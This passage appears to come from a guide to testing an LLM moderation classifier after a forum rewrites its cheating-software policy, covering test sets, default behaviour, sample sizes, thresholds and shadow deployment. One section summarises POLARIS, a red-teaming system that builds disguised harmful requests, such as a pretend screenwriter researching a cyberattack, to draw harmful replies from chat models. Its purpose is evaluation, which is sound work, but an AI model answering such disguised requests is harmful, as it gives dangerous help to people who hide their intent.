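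OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) recommends using the model to test and revise the policy. Policy experts label a small "golden set" of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples without access to the experts' labels. The experts then review the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarify the policy and repeat. OpenAI reports that this shortens policy development from months to hours.

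The method is good for finding ambiguous wording, but it has two weaknesses as a test. After several rounds of editing, the policy may work only on the examples the experts used to edit it, so the forum should hold back some labelled cases for a final test. If the experts keep rewording a rule until the model's labels match theirs, they may also gradually give up the rule they wanted.

Following published advice on wording could prevent some of these disagreements. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, which summarises guidance for OpenAI's guard, recommends four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria for violations and non-violations, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous content to a person. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, by former safety leads at OpenAI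 and Meta, warns that putting a policy in a prompt works well only if the policy is carefully written. Any examples in the policy have to be kept out of the test set, because the classifier would see their answers.

### Compare the old policy, the new policy and no policy

The forum's final test set has 60 posts of each of four types. The forum classifies every post under both the old policy and the new one, using the same model and settings.

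| Posts | Correct verdict, old → new | Moved rightly | Moved wrongly | Stayed, right under new policy | Stayed, wrong under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of cheating software, no link | Violation → allowed | 51 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Link to a reload macro | Allowed → violation | 33 | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| Link to an aimbot | Violation → violation | – | 4 | 56 | 0 |
| Other posts, including talk about macros | Allowed → allowed | – | 2 | 57 | 1 |

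Under the new policy, the classifier is right on 203 of 240 posts, or 85%. Looking only at this overall accuracy makes it easy to miss the problem with the macro clause, where 24 of 60 verdicts are stuck. Three discussions whose verdicts stayed the same are now right, but they aren't evidence of success because the classifier had wrongly passed them under the old policy.

A third run, with no policy, shows what the model does by default. The prompt should still ask whether to remove or allow the post but give no criteria, as in the study of override success rates by Barreto and colleagues. With no policy, the forum's classifier passes 22 of the 24 stuck macro links, so the new clause has probably failed to override a default. It also passes 45 of the 51 discussions whose verdicts changed correctly. Those 45 verdicts would have changed without any new policy, so they show that the old ban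 is gone but not that the model used the new permission. The aimbot links are better evidence that the model used the new text, because the classifier flags 56 of them with the new policy and only 20 with none.

ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* describes a hackathon participant who looked for gpt-oss-safeguard's built-in preferences by giving it controversial statements and no policy. (ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, hosts a community for open safety models.) A commercial model run without a policy may still have instructions, since the provider can add hidden ones. Barreto and colleagues used models with downloadable weights to avoid this problem. Hidden instructions can also take priority over the operator's, in which case no rewording of the policy may be enough.

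Some operators already repeat a fixed set of tests after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running such a set automatically whenever the prompt or model changes and comparing the results with the previous ones. That comparison works for the forum's controls but not for its changed cases, whose previous verdicts are now wrong.

The same problem affects ready-made test sets. OpenAI provides one with each of its teen-safety policies and tells developers to run it before releasing an edited prompt. The supplied labels still apply if an edit only makes the policy clearer, but if it changes what the policy prohibits, the developer has to relabel the affected examples before running the test.

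### Check whether the clause changes the verdict

The classifier flags 36 links to reload macros under the new policy, but it may do so for the wrong reason. To find out, the forum edits the new policy and runs the posts again:

| Edit to the new policy | Verdicts that should change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the macro clause ("do not count") | 36 | 27 |
| Reword both sentences | 0 of 240 | 7 |
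| Put the macro sentence first | 0 of 240 | 5 |
| No edit, second run | 0 of 240 | 4 |

Nine links stay flagged after the policy explicitly allows them. The classifier may be reacting to the download link or to the general look of the post. The clause therefore determines the verdict on at most 27 of the 60 macro links, even though the classifier correctly flagged 36.

Reversing the clause is better here than deleting it, because deleting it would leave the correct verdict on reload macros unclear. A stricter test would use the crossed design and swap the status of two types of macro, such as those that reload a weapon and those that sort a player's items.

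Rewording changed seven verdicts, but running an identical prompt twice changed four, so most of the apparent sensitivity could be random variation. The forum should also check that its paraphrase keeps the meaning. Weng and colleagues warn that rewriting a policy to start from what is safe instead of what is unsafe can change the default verdict on borderline cases, even if both versions cover the same risks. For longer lists of rules, Li and colleagues tested both reversed and random orders, which guards against choosing a single order that happens to work.

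The forum should run all these tests on the output it acts on. In Jev-Guard, a separate gate decides whether an AI agent's action can go ahead, and this gate doesn't read the detailed rule that produced the safety diagnosis. So editing that rule can correct the diagnosis without changing what the system blocks.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a classifier misses a share $p$ of the changed cases. The probability that it makes no mistakes on $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result still allows at 95% confidence:

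$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Changed cases tested, no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

Six changed cases per rule, as in Jev-Guard's test, can reveal a clause that the model ignores completely, but they can't show that a clause works reliably. Sixty are enough for many purposes, and fewer are needed to establish a serious failure. The forum's 24 misses in 60 macro links imply a true miss rate of roughly 29% to 53%, and any rate in that range is too high.

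Random sampling is an inefficient way to collect these cases. If the rewrite affects 2% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 posts contains about 20 changed cases. On the forum, 1.5% of posts discuss cheating software without a link and 0.5% link to reload macros, so about 15 of the 20 would be discussions and five would be macro links. Finding 60 macro links would take about 12,000 random posts. Searching takes far less work, but the result applies only to the kind of posts the search finds.

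A Learning a Day suggests about 500 examples for a complex policy. That may be enough to explain the policy to raters, but it leaves few examples for testing each clause. If the policy has 20 clauses with 25 examples each, a classifier with a perfect score on one clause could still have a miss rate of 11% on that clause.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and that the operator hasn't edited the policy to suit them. Sixty versions of one sentence may provide little more evidence than one case. If the forum rewords its macro clause until all 60 links pass, it needs 60 new links to test the new wording.

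### Can a program write the test cases?

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, describe POLARIS, a system that generates test cases from a written policy. (They are not the team behind CaseLaw.) The system works in three stages:

1. **Logic.** A language model splits the policy into single prohibitions and translates each into a logical formula. "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules, each with its own conditions for a violation.
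2. **Graph.** The people and objects in the rules become points in a network, and the actions become links between them. POLARIS merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user". A language model then adds plausible connections, for instance that a chemistry lab contains precursor chemicals.
3. **Queries.** POLARIS takes random paths through the network, such as a user who acts as a screenwriter and researches a cyberattack. A language model turns each path into a request, often with an innocent setting that disguises its purpose.

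POLARIS generated 28,660 queries from 16 policies of nine AI companies and prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents, with at least one query for every rule. This took just under five hours and cost \$70.52. Half of the cost was for building the network, so further queries cost only about \$0.94 per thousand. This is inexpensive for an operator that would otherwise write every case by hand.

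The queries also exposed many failures in six older chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, POLARIS got 13,722 harmful replies from Mistral-7B, while the best existing benchmark got 2,850. On Llama 2, POLARIS got 832 and the SOS-Bench benchmark got 1,034. Lu and colleagues chose to report the number of failures instead of the failure rate because queries are so easy to generate. The counts therefore show that POLARIS finds many failures, but not that each of its queries is harder for a model to handle safely than those in other benchmarks.

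The evidence that POLARIS translates policies correctly is weaker. A language model judged 92% of the logical formulas correct on average, with a range of 78% to 100% across sources. An automatic filter removes badly formed and contradictory formulas, and Lu and colleagues say this effectively cancels the effect of the remaining errors. But a consistent formula can still misstate the policy. For example, "Any discussion of cheating software is a violation" would pass a consistency check even though the forum's new policy allows discussion.

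The logic may also matter less than one would expect from the method's name. When a language model wrote queries directly from the policy, 88.9% matched the prohibition they were meant to test, compared with 92.9% for the full system. A small forum could get most of the benefit by asking a general model for test cases and having moderators check the labels.

POLARIS generates only violations, which is its main limitation for testing a policy rewrite. The forum also needs posts that the new policy allows, to test the looser clause and to measure false alarms. Lu and colleagues used only single messages, and they tested chatbots that answer requests rather than classifiers that judge them. In principle, the same approach could translate the old and new policies into formulas and generate cases on which the formulas differ, as the forum did by hand with $C\land\lnot L$ and $\lnot C\land M\land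 L$. People would still have to label these cases, because an error in the translation would affect both the test case and its expected verdict.

### Reset the threshold

If the classifier produces scores, the forum should check whether its old threshold still suits the new policy. It needs fresh labelled posts for this, because choosing a threshold on the test set would make the test results look too good. These posts also have to include plenty of ordinary ones, which are left out of the set of changed cases by design.

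| Threshold | Macro links caught, of 60 | Harmless posts flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.35 | 51 | 31 |

Every 10,000 ordinary posts include about 50 macro links and 9,650 posts that break no rule. Lowering the threshold would catch about 12 more of the links but wrongly remove about 220 more harmless posts, so the forum keeps 0.50 and looks for another solution. If a guard returns only a verdict, the operator can't adjust a threshold and has to change the wording, the model or the rules for human review instead.

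### Run both policies on live traffic

Before the new policy takes effect, the forum can send each incoming post to the classifier twice, once with the old policy and once with the new, and act only on the old policy's verdict. Moderators then review the posts on which the verdicts differ. This tests the actual prompt-building software on incoming posts, so it can expose a missing clause or a truncated policy. Both runs use the same model, so the forum is also unlikely to mistake the effect of a model update for the effect of the rewrite.

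Suppose the forum had used the rewrite without fixing the macro clause. The two verdicts might differ on 236 out of 10,000 posts. Moderators would find that 155 of the changes were right, 20 aimbot links would now stay up, and 61 harmless posts would now come down. Reviewing 236 posts is manageable, and it would give the forum a good idea of the errors the rewrite introduces.

Comparing the two policies' verdicts would not reveal the errors that the rewrite leaves in place. At the rates in the forum's earlier test, about 20 macro links would pass under both policies and 15 discussions would be flagged under both. These 35 posts would be among the 9,764 on which the verdicts agree. Moderators would need to read more than 800 of those at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. They should instead search those 9,764 posts for mentions of macros or cheating software.

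After this trial, the operator can introduce the policy in stages. OpenAI often deploys new models with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of computing power for safety checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks, according to its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard. Complaints reveal many of the mistakes, but users suffer from those mistakes, so this approach suits dangerous content better than a forum's rule about macros.

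### What to do when a test fails

The right response depends on the cause. If people disagree about the label, the forum should clarify the policy. If the scores for changed cases moved in the right direction but did not cross the threshold, changing the threshold may help. The forum's macro clause has a different problem, which is that the classifier reverts to its default.

An easy first attempt is to judge the clause separately. The forum asks the classifier only "Does this post link to a macro that reloads a weapon?" and flags the post if the answer is yes or if the classifier finds a violation under the full policy. Of 60 new macro links, the classifier catches 55 with the single question and 36 with the full policy. False alarms can add up when a method judges each rule separately, so the forum also has to repeat its test on harmless posts.

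If the separate check disagrees with the full policy, the forum can send the post to a moderator or to a slower model that writes out its reasoning. This can also catch posts that the full policy wrongly passed, which a second check on flagged posts alone would miss. If the two disagree on 90 of 10,000 posts and the slower model takes seven seconds per disputed post, it would need less than 11 minutes.

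Training on labelled cases takes the most work and makes sense mainly for rules that will last. The training set should include similar posts with opposite verdicts and exclude the test cases. The operator then has to repeat the whole test, because fine-tuning lowered the override success rate in most of the combinations Barreto and colleagues tried.

Barreto and colleagues also used TRAK, which estimates how strongly each training example influenced a verdict. They found that the training examples usually had less influence on stuck verdicts than on those that changed. The influence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in six of eight combinations, although they report seven. An operator could therefore add training examples that resemble the stuck cases, such as more links to reload macros, but they didn't test whether this would change those verdicts.

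If none of these methods works, the forum can still adopt the part of the rewrite that passed. It could allow discussion of cheating software immediately and have moderators check links to macros until a classifier can enforce that clause.
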